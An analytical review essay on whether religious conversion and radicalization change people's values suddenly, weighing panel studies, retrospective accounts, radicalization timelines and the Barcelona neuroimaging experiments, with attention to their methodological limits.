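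The fifth condition contradicts the idea of a lone convert struck by a revelation. The group's Korean missionary first won over a housewife called Bertha (all the names are pseudonyms). The next converts were two of Bertha's friends, one friend's husband, and a coworker of his. Members often became attached to the group while they still found its teachings strange. A graduate student called Lester turned his life over to the missionary weeks before he could fully reconcile her teachings with his intellect.

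Lofland watched the group from early 1962 to mid-1963, so he and Stark could observe some of these changes as they happened, an advantage over interviewing converts years later. But they had full information on only 15 of the 21 converts, and they built the model from the same people it was meant to explain. They also acknowledged that the converts' problems were much like other people's, and that the converts seemed to feel them more acutely.

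*Spiritual Conversion* (Zinnbauer and Pargament, 1998) reports that later attempts to predict who would convert had limited success. It describes a 1972 study by Seggar and Kunz of new Mormons, who gradually came to identify with their church but did not change their core beliefs. Zinnbauer and Pargament object that joining a religious group is not the same as converting, as do Snow and Machalek (1983). The objection is fair, but it also means that someone can make a new commitment without deep change. Edward Breschel notes in an encyclopedia entry that Lofland later called his model of conversion an example of how to study one movement, not a theory of all conversions.

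### How many people joined and stayed?

In the 1970s, critics accused the Unification Church of brainwashing its recruits. If its methods were irresistible, most people exposed to them should have joined. The sociologist Eileen Barker tested this in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984) by following more than 1,000 people who attended the church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. About 90% did not join, and most of those who did had left within two years, so fewer than one in twenty attendees became lasting members.

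These figures are consistent with strong pressure, but not with irresistible influence. One in ten is a high rate for a movement that asks people to reorganise their whole lives. But people who agreed to attend were probably already more interested than most, so the workshops may have persuaded fewer of them than the figure suggests. The departures also show that a quick commitment can be temporary. Some who left may have held new values for a while, and others may never have acquired any, but membership figures do not show which.

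### Learning how to tell the story

Most evidence about conversion comes from converts, who often learn from their group what a conversion should be like. The eighteenth-century American theologian Jonathan Edwards described how this shapes their accounts, in a passage that James quotes. At first the experience is a "confused chaos". The convert then picks out the parts that match the steps the church teaches, thinks and talks about them, and gradually forgets the rest. The resulting account can be misleading even when no one is lying.

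Sociologists call this biographical reconstruction. VCU's *Organizing Questions* summarises David Snow's account, in which converts discard their old identity, reorganise their life story around the group's ideas, and adopt a single explanation for everything that happens to them. Snow and Phillips's *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* reassessed the seven conditions and points to a problem with the first, tension. Converts tend to search their past for unhappiness, and their new movement encourages this. A convert may therefore report years of tension partly because the group teaches that life outside it is miserable. McKinnon also treats this retelling as a serious challenge for sociologists who rely on converts' accounts, including Lofland and Stark.

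Churches differ in the conversion story they expect. James observed that people in revivalist churches commonly agonized over sin before converting, whereas this was unusual among Catholics, who relied more on the sacraments. The two groups may have differed in what they felt, how they described it, or both.

Some churches may teach their members to tell a gradual story instead. *Religious conversion and self transformation* (Stout and Dein, 2013) reports interviews with 11 born-again Christians from a Church of England congregation in London. Most described slowly committing to beliefs that had long been in the background. A few named an exact moment, but it always followed a period of searching. One woman dated her decision to about February 2002, after months or even years of looking for answers. Their church did not hold public declarations of dramatic conversions, and it encouraged newcomers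 to explore their faith through courses and discussion groups. The researchers also recruited participants from the interviewer's own discussion group. These accounts are therefore no more neutral than those of revivalist converts.

### Asking teenagers before they went to camp

A researcher can avoid much of this problem by finding people who are likely to convert soon and questioning them beforehand. *Longitudinal Study of Religious and Spiritual Transformation in Adolescents Attending Young Life* (Schnitker, Felke, Barrett and Emmons, 2014) surveyed Western European teenagers going to an evangelical summer camp. At the end of camp, organisers invite everyone to commit or recommit their lives to Jesus. The teenagers, whose average age was about 16, filled in questionnaires up to two weeks before camp, on the journey home, and a year later.

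Of the 134 people who answered on the way home from camp, 42 said they had recommitted their lives to God and only two said they had committed for the first time. The study is therefore mostly about people renewing a faith they already had. Only 45 of the original 137 completed all three surveys, and ten of them had recommitted at camp.

The teenagers' declarations did little to predict how religious they would be a year later. Recommitment correlated at only 0.10 with change in religious commitment and 0.09 with change in spirituality. With 45 people, the study could have missed a modest link, but these results don't support the idea that a declaration at camp marks a lasting change. Over the year, religious commitment rose by at least half a standard deviation in nine teenagers, fell by at least that much in 11, and changed less in the other 25.

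Their memories were also unreliable, or at least uncertain. A year after camp, 22% were not sure whether they had recommitted there, and 27% were not sure whether they had made a first commitment. Some may have decided that their emotions at camp had not amounted to a real commitment. The later survey alone could not have shown what they had thought at the time.

Teenagers who had recommitted did report better well-being a year later than others who had started at a similar level, but they did not score higher on a combined measure of gratitude, patience and responsibility. Teenagers whose religious commitment grew over the year did improve on that measure, but Schnitker and colleagues could not tell which change caused the other. They also didn't ask the teenagers to rank their values, so the study tests whether a sudden commitment lasts, not whether priorities change suddenly.

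### Sudden transformations in adults

In the best-known study of sudden change in adults, the psychologists William Miller and Janet C'de Baca asked people about their values only after the change. They studied what they call quantum change, a sudden and lasting personal transformation that may or may not be religious. They found volunteers through a newspaper story in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and interviewed 55 people, on average 11 years after the event, according to Miller's summary of the research, *Quantum Change*.

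*Quantum Change* (Miller and C'de Baca, 2001) describes two overlapping types of sudden personal change. In the insightful type, a person suddenly understands something about themselves or the world. In the mystical type, they feel that something greater than themselves is acting on them. One woman heard a voice promising to be with her always, and said she stopped drinking that day and never wanted to drink again. Most participants could still give the date and time of their experience, and more than four in five said it had taken them completely by surprise.

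A change that surprises someone may still have been building up. BYU News' *Psychologists* describes a later study by Jon Skalski and Sam Hardy of 14 people with similar experiences, who had all been under overwhelming stress beforehand. Skalski compared the change to water coming to the boil, which looks abrupt although the water has been heating for some time. But he and Hardy interviewed people an average of nine years later, so these participants too may have remembered their earlier lives as worse than they were.

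Miller and C'de Baca's participants also ranked a list of values twice, once as they remembered holding them before the experience and once as they held them at the time of the study. Men typically put wealth, adventure and achievement at the top of the first ranking, and spirituality, personal peace and family at the top of the second. Women moved from family, independence and career to growth, self-esteem and spirituality. If these rankings are accurate, the changes are among the largest recorded in adults' values.

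The men's answers roughly follow the trade-offs in Schwartz's circle of values. This is some evidence that their accounts are accurate, because the changes people remember often don't follow those trade-offs. But a man who knows the story of Scrooge could produce the same pattern by describing his former self as greedy. Miller also reports that participants were far more alike after their experiences than before. They may have come to hold similar values, or learned similar ways of describing a changed life.

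Ordinary ageing could also account for part of the difference. An average of 11 years had passed, and values tend to drift in a similar direction with age. A ranking made once, long after the event, cannot separate what changed that day from what changed over the following decade. Many participants told Miller and C'de Baca that their experience had never ended and was still giving them new ways of seeing things. That fits a slow change of values after a sudden experience at least as well as it fits a sudden change.

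C'de Baca and a colleague questioned participants again about ten years after the first interviews, and they reported that the change had lasted. This is some evidence that it was not just a passing enthusiasm. But the participants were again judging how much they themselves had changed, and by then many had been telling the story for two decades.

Miller and C'de Baca's study also has a recruitment problem, because it appealed for people whose lives had been transformed, and someone whose revelation faded after a month would be unlikely to answer. The study can therefore show what lasting transformations are like, but not how often sudden experiences lead to them. Miller and C'de Baca say that the traces of most mystical experiences fade within hours or days.

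Even these volunteers had not changed in every way. One was still a nurse and thought her compassion had not changed. Another still had trouble with his temper. A man who had what he called an incredible experience still put things off and took his family for granted. Miller and C'de Baca cite his as a mystical experience that did not become a turning point.

Zinnbauer and Pargament's study suggests that a sudden experience may not produce a larger change than a gradual one. They compared Christian students who had converted, students who had slowly become more religious, and students whose religion had not changed. The first two groups reported much more personal change than the third, but they did not differ strongly from each other. The students described their past selves from memory. Panel studies that follow converts over time avoid that problem, but they usually leave a year or more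 between surveys, which is too long to show whether values changed suddenly.

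## What changes in converts, and can conversion be foreseen?

Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo (1999) reviewed the research on converts in *Religious Conversion and Personality Change* and concluded that conversion has minimal effect on basic traits such as the Big Five (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience). But it can profoundly change a person's goals, feelings, attitudes and behaviour, along with their sense of who they are and what life means. They found the same pattern whether people converted suddenly or gradually, and whether they joined an old religion or a new movement.

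Values are close to goals in this scheme, so converts' values should change a lot and their traits very little. However, Paloutzian and colleagues acknowledged that most of the research relied on converts' memories or on a single round of questions. Since then, several teams have measured people before they converted.

### Forty-six converts

The closest test of the claim about values is a three-year online survey of Chinese adults, mostly recruited in Hong Kong and Macau. *In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion*, by Hui, Cheung and colleagues, reports that of 455 people who were not Christians at the start, 46 called themselves Christians three years later. All but two of the 46 had previously had no religion, and their average age was about 24. The researchers compared the converts with 92 people who stayed non-Christian and 92 who were Christian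 throughout, matching the groups on gender, age, education and income.

The converts' Big Five traits changed no differently from anyone else's, as one would expect from the 1999 review. But five of Schwartz's ten values changed differently across the three groups. The last column of the table shows how much of the variation in people's changes is explained by their group.

| Value | Converts | Other groups | Variation explained |
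|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | Rose | Fell slightly among Christians | 5.7% |
| Achievement | Fell steeply | Fell less | 4.0% |
| Benevolence | Rose | Fell in both | 3.8% |
| Conformity | Fell | Did not fall in the same way | 3.5% |
| Power | Changed little | Rose among non-believers | 3.5% |

If the converts were the only group that differed, these percentages would mean their average change differed from everyone else's by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations. That is several times the shift in most young Europeans' values after the 2008 financial crisis. But with only 46 converts, a difference usually has to look large to reach statistical significance, so the significant ones are probably overestimates. Individual converts also varied, and if their changes followed a bell curve, the figures for benevolence imply that about a third came to value it less.

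The pattern only partly fits Schwartz's circle of values. Benevolence rose and achievement, on the opposite side of the circle, fell. But conformity also fell, although it should have risen with its neighbour, tradition. Hui and colleagues suggest that becoming a Christian in a largely secular society requires people to be willing to defy others' expectations, and that conformity may recover once converts settle into a church. Their discussion also lists power among the values converts gave up, although the converts' scores for power hardly changed.

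The rise in tradition is less informative than it looks. Schwartz defines tradition partly as accepting the customs of one's religion, so a new Christian will tend to score higher almost by definition. The tradition questions also fitted together poorly, with a reliability of only 0.35, where 1 is perfect. Hui and colleagues also tested 23 traits, values, beliefs and symptoms for differences in change, so they could expect about one significant result by chance. They found eight, so chance is unlikely to explain them all, but it could explain any one of them.

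The converts' values probably changed, but less than the word "transformation" suggests. Nobody can tell how quickly they changed, because the participants rated their values only at the beginning and end of the three years.

### What converts remember and what panels record

A Dutch panel followed many more converts, but it tracked their beliefs, practices, traits and well-being rather than their values. Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues (*Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion*, 2024) used 11 waves of data from about 20,000 adults, 181 of whom converted to Christianity. When they converted, these adults became slightly less emotionally stable, extraverted and agreeable, but their well-being did not change.

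Converts remember the opposite. Hui and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Halama and Lačná, who asked converts and people close to them to describe the converts' personalities before and after conversion. Both groups recalled improvements in those same three traits, as well as in conscientiousness and self-esteem. Their agreement doesn't necessarily confirm the converts' accounts, because the people close to them were also looking back and may have heard the converts' stories many times.

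Remembered changes in values are also much larger than measured ones. The men in Miller and C'de Baca's study of sudden transformations typically recalled that their top three values had all been replaced. Hui and colleagues found a shift of roughly half a standard deviation, which would move an average person only to about the 69th percentile. However, Miller and C'de Baca had advertised for people whose lives had been transformed, so some of the gap reflects who took part rather than faulty memory.

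The Hong Kong converts became noticeably less anxious and stressed, while the Dutch converts' well-being stayed the same. But the Hong Kong converts had started out about 0.4 standard deviations more anxious than the matched non-believers. People who are unusually anxious when first measured tend to be closer to average later, whether or not they convert, so conversion may not explain all of the improvement.

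New Zealand has an even larger panel. Stronge, Bulbulia and colleagues (2020) used it in *Religion and the Development of Character* to look for personality changes before and after people gained or lost a religion. A Patheos summary says the study covered 31,604 recent converts or deconverts, but that is almost certainly the size of the whole panel, since only about 3% of participants in the Dutch panel were converts or deconverts. The New Zealand study also measured traits, so it can test the 1999 review's claim that traits stay the same, but not its claim that goals change.

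American evangelicals often expect being "born again" to change how a person lives. The political scientist Ryan Burge (2020) tested this with three panel surveys, in each of which the same people answered questions three times. About one person in ten started or stopped calling themselves born-again over an average of five years. Just over half of the newly born-again went to church as often as before, and between 17% and 24% went less often. Fewer than one in ten moved up by more than two points on a six-point attendance scale. Overall, becoming born-again predicted a 7% rise in attendance and no significant change in support for the Republicans or Democrats.

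Some of these people may not have converted. Burge notes that respondents may not understand what "born-again" means, and someone who answers the question differently from one survey to the next would count as a convert without having changed. Including such people would make the average effect of conversion look smaller than it is. Others may have started going to church well before they adopted the label. Even so, dramatic changes in behaviour seem rare among adults who start calling themselves born-again. The 1999 review said only that conversion can transform people's lives, not that it usually does.

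### Years after joining

Values might also change slowly after conversion, as people spend years in a church. Chan, Lau and colleagues, in *Causal relationship between religiosity and value priorities*, looked for such changes using data from the same project as Hui and colleagues. In 2009, 1,242 Christians, who had converted almost ten years earlier on average, differed from 2,006 non-believers on all ten values. The largest gap was in tradition, on which Christians scored about 0.9 standard deviations higher.

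Three years later, Chan and colleagues questioned 695 of these people again. Compared with non-believers who had given similar answers in 2009, Christians now scored higher on tradition and lower on hedonism, self-direction and security. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that religion was still changing the Christians' values.

But the comparison could produce the same result even if nobody's values had changed. Christians usually score higher on tradition, so if a Christian and a non-believer had the same score in 2009, the Christian's was probably low by his own standards and the non-believer's high. When both return to their usual levels, the Christian will seem to have gained. This is a particular problem for tradition because the questions were so unreliable. And in Hui's study, which used some of the same people, tradition fell slightly among those who stayed Christian.

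Chan and colleagues also divided faith maturity, or how fully people live out their religion, into two parts. The "vertical" part is a person's relationship with God, and the "horizontal" part is concern for other people and for social justice. Among 288 Christians, those with a stronger vertical faith in 2009 later put more weight on security and less on self-direction. Those with a stronger horizontal faith did the reverse. (The paper's abstract describes these as changes over two years, but the participants rated their values again after three.)

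If these results hold, becoming more devout can raise or lower the same value, depending on the kind of devotion. But the two parts of faith maturity together explained only about 2% of the variation in each value's later scores. Four of the 20 results were significant, all fairly weak, and chance alone would produce about one.

Values may also affect faith. Christians who cared more about benevolence in 2009 grew slightly more in both kinds of faith over the next two years. Chan and colleagues cite similar evidence from New Zealand, where Christians who placed less value on openness to change came to identify more strongly with their religion a year later. Both findings concern people who were already Christian, so they don't show whether values predict conversion.

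### Who will convert?

Hui and colleagues tested whether people become Christians because the religion suits their personality and values, because they are in distress or have been through a major life event, or because they follow their friends into it. None of these factors reliably predicted who would convert. Lofland and Stark, by contrast, found that personal bonds drew people into a small religious movement. The two results may be compatible, because Hui and colleagues asked about close friends only at the start of their study, and some converts may have later met the friends who influenced them.

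A null result with 46 converts can rule out large differences but not small ones. If future converts differed from other non-Christians by half a standard deviation on some trait, a test comparing 46 converts with 92 others on that trait alone would detect the difference about 80% of the time. If the difference were 0.2 standard deviations, the test would detect it only about 20% of the time. Hui and colleagues tested all ten values together, which makes a difference in just one even harder to detect.

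The result is therefore strong evidence that future converts did not already value tradition as much as Christians did. If they had, they would have scored about 0.9 standard deviations above other non-Christians. But Christians and non-believers differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations on universalism, so future converts could already have resembled Christians on that value without the study detecting it.

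Larger studies do find links of this kind. Lenhausen, Schwaba and colleagues (2023), in *Transactional effects between personality and religiosity*, cite earlier findings that personality differences predict later changes in how religious people are. But a difference small enough for the Hong Kong study to have easily missed would be little help in predicting who will convert. If future converts scored half a standard deviation higher on some trait, and one person in ten converted, about 20% of the highest-scoring tenth would convert. Most people predicted to convert on this basis would not, and attempts to predict who will join an extremist movement have the same problem.

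One answer did predict conversion in Hong Kong. Non-Christians who thought there was only one true religion had about 19 times the odds of converting. That figure is very uncertain, partly because the paper's standard error and test statistic for it don't agree. Depending on which is right, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 4 or as high as 100. The answer also expresses a belief about the world rather than a value, and some who gave it may already have suspected that Christianity was the one true religion.

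Changes in behaviour may be a better warning. In the Dutch panel, future converts more often prayed and went to services as their conversion approached, although their belief in God did not grow. Their families might have noticed the change. But a person who has begun to pray and go to church may already be converting, so these signs might give only short notice.

Distress is a less specific sign of conversion, because it may accompany religious change in general rather than finding faith in particular. *Religious switching and mental disorders in young adulthood*, which used records covering everyone born in Finland between 1986 and 2003, links poorer mental health both to joining the Lutheran church and to leaving it. Some of these links weakened when the researchers compared siblings, which suggests that family background explains part of them.

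### Losing a religion

It seems easier to predict who will leave a religion than who will join one. *Psychological changes during faith exit* (Hui, Cheung and colleagues, 2018) followed 632 Chinese Protestants, 188 of whom stopped calling themselves Protestants within three years. *What are the psychological effects of losing your religion?* (Jarrett, 2018) reports that at the start of the study, the leavers already cared less about conformity, tradition and benevolence than those who stayed, and more about self-direction, hedonism and power. They were also less emotionally stable and less trusting. After that, their values changed much like other Christians' values, except that the importance they gave to stimulation rose more.

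Hui and colleagues conclude that the leavers' values may have begun to change long before they stopped identifying as Christian. That would make leaving the last step of a gradual change rather than the cause of a sudden one. But the leavers may never have shared other Christians' priorities. A young man who grew up in the church and always cared more about independence than tradition would look the same in the first survey as one whose values had recently changed.

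The Dutch panel offers more direct evidence that beliefs change gradually. Religious belief and practice declined among its 450 deconverts before, during and after they left Christianity. The deconverts also became less agreeable, conscientious and open when they left.

The Hong Kong converts became less anxious and stressed on average, whereas about half of the Chinese leavers had fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety afterwards and the other half had more, so deconversion is not simply conversion in reverse. But the difference in predictability between conversion and deconversion may be partly due to sample size, because with 188 leavers Hui and colleagues could detect differences about half as large as they could with 46 converts.

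Doubts may appear much earlier than these three-year studies can show. *Characteristics, predictors and outcomes of religious deconversion* draws on two decades of research in Germany and the United States, including 502 people whom researchers questioned more than once. About eight years, on average, before people reported having left their childhood religion, they had given low ratings to the truth of its texts and teachings and to their own religiousness. However, the eight years are counted from when they reported leaving, and some may have stopped believing before researchers first questioned them.

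## How fast do people radicalize, and can anyone tell who will?

Radicalization is the process by which someone comes to hold extreme political or religious views, or to support or commit violence in their name. It can overlap with religious conversion, since many jihadists are converts to Islam. Some panel studies of conversion surveyed people before they converted, but researchers who study radicalization usually start with people who have already committed a crime and reconstruct their earlier lives from court files, news reports and interviews. They therefore know a lot about the steps some extremists took, but much less about people who took the same steps and then stopped.

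### Extreme opinions and violent acts

The word "radicalization" became central to European policy after the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005, because the attackers had grown up in Europe and governments wanted to know what had turned them against their own countrymen. Egmont Institute's *Radicalisation* (2019) calls it a "sloppy notion" that is still ill-defined and controversial fifteen years after officials adopted it. One reason is that the word covers both what people think and what they do.

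The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko separate radical opinion from radical action using two pyramids. At the bottom of the opinion pyramid are people who don't care about a cause. Above them are sympathisers, then people who think violence for the cause is justified, and at the top those who feel a personal duty to use it. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and people who break the law, to terrorists who attack civilians. People don't have to move through the levels of either pyramid in order. A man may join an armed group because his brother is in it and adopt the ideology later, and most people with extreme opinions never act on them.

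In *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* (2018), Pretus, Hamid and colleagues surveyed 535 Moroccan men aged 18 to 42 in neighbourhoods around Barcelona, chosen because their residents fitted the profile of past recruits. Ninety-five of the men (18%) said they would be willing to fight and die on their own for causes that jihadist groups promote, such as strict religious law in all Muslim lands. Nobody tracked the men afterwards, but if such answers often led to action, Spain would have far more attackers than it does.

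A violent act is also poor evidence of new values. A young man who has always prized excitement and status may join a militant group because he now believes it offers both. Jayasumana and Klausen (2021), in *Dynamic, Graph-Based Risk Assessments for the Detection of Violent Extremist Radicalization Trajectories*, suspect that this is common. Nearly half of the 1,241 American and British jihadists in their wider dataset went abroad to fight or tried to. Jayasumana and Klausen infer that a taste for adventure drove these people more than anger about life at home. The inference is shaky, because someone furious about wars in Muslim countries would also have a reason to go there.

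### Where the clock starts and stops

In *A Behavioral Study of the Radicalization Trajectories*, Klausen (2016) reconstructed the lives of 135 Americans who had become jihadists while living in the United States. She measured how long each person took to go from first showing interest in jihadist ideology, such as by downloading propaganda, to dying in a terrorist act, leaving to join a group abroad, or being arrested on charges that led to a conviction. For the 125 people with enough information, the median was 50 months. The slowest quarter took more than seven years, and the fastest quarter typically took one or two.

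Klausen also timed a shorter period, from the first visible changes in how someone lived, such as attacking relatives for their lack of piety, to when they began planning a crime. Excluding the slowest tenth in both cases, the full process took about 38 months and the shorter period about 12. Depending on which period we measure, then, much the same group of people radicalized in about three years or about one.

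The recorded end point of radicalization depends partly on the police. In 2010 the FBI arrested Elton Simpson, who was planning to join the Somali group al-Shabaab, but a court convicted him only of lying about his plans and put him on probation. In May 2015 he attacked an exhibition of cartoons of Muhammad in Garland, Texas. If prosecutors had convicted him of a terrorism offence in 2010, his recorded radicalization would have been about five years shorter, even though his views would have changed at the same speed.

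For the later report, Jayasumana and Klausen measured how quickly 299 jihadists, 245 American and 54 British, radicalized between 2001 and 2020. They did the same for 21 violent "incels", men who blame women for their lack of sexual partners. Over half of the incels had earlier links to other violent movements, often white supremacist or neo-Nazi ones.

| People | Clock starts | Clock stops | Median length |
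|---|---|---|---|
| 125 American jihadists (Klausen) | First interest in the ideology | Arrest, death or departure | 50 months |
| 299 American and British jihadists (Jayasumana and Klausen) | First sign of growing extremism | Final criminal act, arrest or departure | 24 months |
| 21 incels (Jayasumana and Klausen) | First sign of growing extremism | Violent act or attempt | 36 months |

The jihadists' times in the later report varied widely, with a standard deviation of 31 months. A few people took very long, which raised the mean to 34 months, well above the median. With so much variation and only 21 incels, the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Jayasumana and Klausen also write that most individuals reach the point of action in less than a year, but their median of two years contradicts this.

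It is unclear why the median fell from 50 months to 24 between the two reports. Adding Britons explains almost none of the drop, since the Americans alone had a median of 24.5 months. People in the newer cases may have radicalized faster, or the coders may have dated the start of radicalization later.

How long people took also depended on what they ended up doing. Those who only went abroad to fight took a median of 15 months, and those who only planned or carried out violence at home took 18. People who only raised money, recruited or preached took 34 months, and those involved in both kinds of violence took 40. Jayasumana and Klausen think this last group took longest because its members had evaded the police. The figures therefore reflect opportunity and luck as well as conviction.

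Other differences have not been confirmed. In Klausen's first report, women took 28 months and men 52, and people raised as Muslims took 37 months and converts 54. In the larger group, women took 20 months and men 24, a difference that was not statistically significant, and converts took as long as everyone else.

None of these timelines measures values, so a person's priorities could have changed at any point between the first video and the arrest, or not at all. Half of the 299 were also under 24 at the end of the process, and it is less surprising for priorities to shift over two years at that age than at fifty.

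### Has it become faster?

Klausen found that radicalization took a median of 64 months for people who began before 2010 and 18.5 months for those who began later. She suggests that social media made recruitment more efficient and that the Islamic State made joining easier by accepting nearly anyone.

But much of this difference could arise even if the speed of radicalization had not changed, because the data ended in about 2015. Suppose radicalization takes anything from zero to ten years, with every length equally likely. The data would include everyone who began in January 2001, and their median would be five years. For people who began in January 2012, the median would be only two years, because anyone who took longer than four years would not yet be in the data.

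Grouping people by when they acted can reduce this problem, since someone who acted in 2016 could have begun at any time. The START research consortium at the University of Maryland seems to have done this for American foreign fighters. START's *Use of Social Media by US Extremists* (2018) reports that the average time from first exposure to extremist beliefs to taking part in extremist acts fell from about 18 months in 2005 to 13 months in 2016. That is a fall of about a quarter, compared with 70% in Klausen's figures. Even this smaller fall may be partly misleading, because the Islamic State attracted many newcomers at once in 2014, and soon afterwards only the quickest of them would have had time to act.

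START's figures come from PIRUS, a database of Islamist, far-right and far-left extremists who radicalized in the United States (Beth Schwartz, *Updates from the Profiles of Individual Radicalization in the United States*, 2015). It has been more useful for comparing how violent these groups are than how fast they radicalize. In 2022 Katarzyna Jasko, Gary LaFree and colleagues found that the far-left extremists in PIRUS were less likely to have used violence than the Islamist and far-right extremists, who were about equally likely to have done so. PIRUS includes only people whose extremism came to public attention, so this may not be true of everyone who holds such views.

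### Six weeks or less

Wil van Gemert, then deputy director of the European police agency Europol, said that some people had gone from "zero to hero" in six weeks or less (Carroll, *It Takes As Little As Six Weeks To Morph From Regular Joe*). The European Union's counter-terrorism coordinator said that teenagers were radicalizing online and leaving for Syria after only 15 days (Banks, 2016, *EU counter-terrorism chief*).

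Klausen's data suggest that such cases are rare. The fastest people she studied took about four months. If none of 125 people took as little as six weeks, the true share among similar offenders is probably below 3%. This does not refute van Gemert, who was talking about examples rather than a typical recruit and may have known of European cases that researchers have never coded.

Officials may also measure radicalization from a later point than researchers do. An FBI official told Klausen that the opportunity to intervene lasted days, not weeks, but families and police can only count from when they notice something. Van Gemert added that some of these people offered to carry out attacks to atone for past "un-Islamic" behaviour. A man who feels guilty for drinking or stealing by Islamic standards already accepts those standards to some degree. His belief about how he could make amends may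 be what changed in six weeks.

Friends or relatives drew in all of Klausen's fastest cases, who radicalized in four to six months. Personal bonds mattered in the same way for Lofland and Stark's converts. The internet has become a more common starting point, but it has not replaced these bonds. About a fifth of people who radicalized before 2010 first encountered extremism online, compared with half of those who radicalized later. Few in either group radicalized entirely online or entirely offline.

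### Younger suspects

Authorities increasingly worry about children. In October 2024 Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, said that 13% of the people it was investigating for involvement in terrorism in the UK were under 18, three times the share of three years earlier. START InSight reports that minors account for 45% of the most complex cases at the radicalization prevention unit in the Swiss canton of Vaud, and that some are ten years old. It also describes a knife attack that an 18-year-old was planning in Switzerland in spring 2025.

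These numbers partly reflect whom teachers and police choose to report. They also provide little evidence about abrupt change in adults, but they do complicate prevention. Counter-terrorism expert Bibi van Ginkel argues that extremists now blend several ideologies and meet in online networks across borders, which makes clear warning signs harder to detect (Asser Institute, *Bibi van Ginkel*, 2025).

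### A need to matter

Two influential explanations of radicalization disagree about what changes in the person. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski thinks everyone needs to matter and to deserve respect. In his account, humiliation, failure or rejection makes this need more urgent. An ideology then presents violence as a way to become important, and a like-minded group rewards anyone who accepts the idea.

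On this account, a recruit's deepest motive may stay the same while his belief about how to satisfy it changes. In 2017 Jasko, LaFree and Kruglanski tested part of the theory using data on about 1,500 people in PIRUS. Those who had suffered social or economic setbacks were more likely to have used violence. But everyone in the sample had already committed a crime for an ideology, so the result doesn't show whether such setbacks make people more likely to become extremists.

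The anthropologist Scott Atran puts more weight on sacred values, which people refuse to trade for material gain. In research on the Israeli–Palestinian dispute and other conflicts, offers of material benefits for giving up a sacred value have provoked outrage. Atran argues that people make the greatest sacrifices when they combine such values with identity fusion, a feeling of oneness with a group so strong that its fate seems their own. He calls these people devoted actors.

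Many sacred values are narrower than the values in Schwartz's circle. The Barcelona researchers' list included a ban on caricatures of Muhammad and the right of Palestinian refugees to return. These are attitudes to particular issues. Someone could come to treat one as non-negotiable without changing how they rank tradition against security or achievement.

The evidence on fusion is mixed. Pretus and colleagues classed 267 of their 535 men as vulnerable to recruitment because they were willing to join, fund or fight for jihadist causes, or to protest violently for them. Of these men, 9% felt fused with jihadist fighters, compared with 3% of the others. The difference fits Atran's theory, but over 90% of the vulnerable men expressed such willingness without feeling fused with the fighters. Fusion may matter more among those who go on to act.

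If Kruglanski is right, a respected job or role might draw someone away from extremism, but on Atran's theory, an offer of a better life could fail or even backfire once a cause has become sacred. The theories can be combined, since a humiliated man might adopt a sacred cause because it makes him feel important. Pretus and colleagues interpret their experiment this way.

### Two experiments in Barcelona

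Hamid, Pretus and colleagues spent almost two years doing fieldwork among Pakistani immigrants in Barcelona for the first experiment, reported in *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* (2019). They surveyed 146 men, of whom 45 endorsed jihad, approved of violence against civilians and were willing to advocate or use violence themselves. They then scanned the brains of the 30 who agreed to take part. All 30 supported Lashkar-e-Taiba, the group that carried out the 2008 attacks in Mumbai.

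In the scanner, the men rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to fight and die for various causes. They averaged 6.6 for sacred causes and 3.8 for others, and answered faster about the sacred ones. Parts of the brain involved in deliberation, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, were less active for sacred causes. Hamid and colleagues conclude that people rely less on weighing pros and cons when a sacred value is at stake.

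That is plausible, but any easy question might also require less deliberation. Activity in the ventromedial area rose with the men's willingness to fight for sacred causes, so they may still have been valuing the options in some sense, even if they were not weighing gains against losses.

The researchers then showed the men invented ratings, presented as the average opinion of the local Pakistani community. When these were two points lower than their own, the men reduced their willingness to fight, for sacred causes as well as others. They gave their new ratings straight after the scan, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. Six months later the researchers reached 18 of the men, who mostly still held the same causes sacred.

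The second experiment tested whether social rejection could make a cause sacred. Pretus and colleagues recruited 38 men, with an average age of 19, from the 267 they considered vulnerable. Each man played a two-minute online ball game with three computer-controlled players that had Spanish names and faces. Half of the men received a fair share of the throws, while the others got the ball only twice in 30 throws.

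The excluded men became more willing than the included men to fight and die for causes that had not been sacred to them. Their willingness to fight for sacred causes did not change. Activity in their left inferior frontal gyrus, on the side of the frontal lobe, was also more similar for the two kinds of cause. Pretus and colleagues describe this as a partial "sacralization effect".

The direct test did not support that claim. After the scan, the researchers checked again which causes the men would refuse to trade. On average, 1.5 of the six non-sacred causes had become sacred for the excluded men and 1.3 for the included men, a difference that chance could easily explain. With answers from only 27 men, the test could have missed a modest effect. But about a fifth of the non-sacred causes became sacred even for the included men, so some of the apparent change must be people answering the same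 question differently an hour later.

The brain results also conflict. Hamid and colleagues found less activity in the inferior frontal gyrus for sacred causes, whereas Pretus and colleagues found more activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus. Hamid and colleagues say their results differ from earlier work because earlier participants only read statements, while theirs rated their willingness to fight. That can't explain the conflict with Pretus and colleagues, whose participants also rated their willingness to fight.

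Neither experiment can show how anyone radicalized. Every man scanned already supported a militant group or had expressed willingness to help such causes, and there are no earlier scans of them. Hamid and colleagues deliberately left out a comparison group of non-radicals, so the differences they found may appear in anyone thinking about something he values deeply. The exclusion game measured only a small, short-term change in what people said they would do.

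### Ten people in a million

Many people feel rejected, so rejection alone cannot identify future terrorists. The same is true of every other known risk factor. In a 2021 review of more than a hundred studies, Michael Wolfowicz and colleagues found that characteristics such as age, sex and income were only weakly linked to radicalization. Factors that also predict ordinary crime, such as low self-control and thrill-seeking, were more strongly linked. Most of the evidence came from one-time surveys, which can't show whether a trait came before the extreme views.

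Informationsdienst Wissenschaft reports that Marc Helbling's research team found that radicals and extremists were often younger men with little education who felt that others did not take them seriously enough. Many people who fit this description will never hurt anyone.

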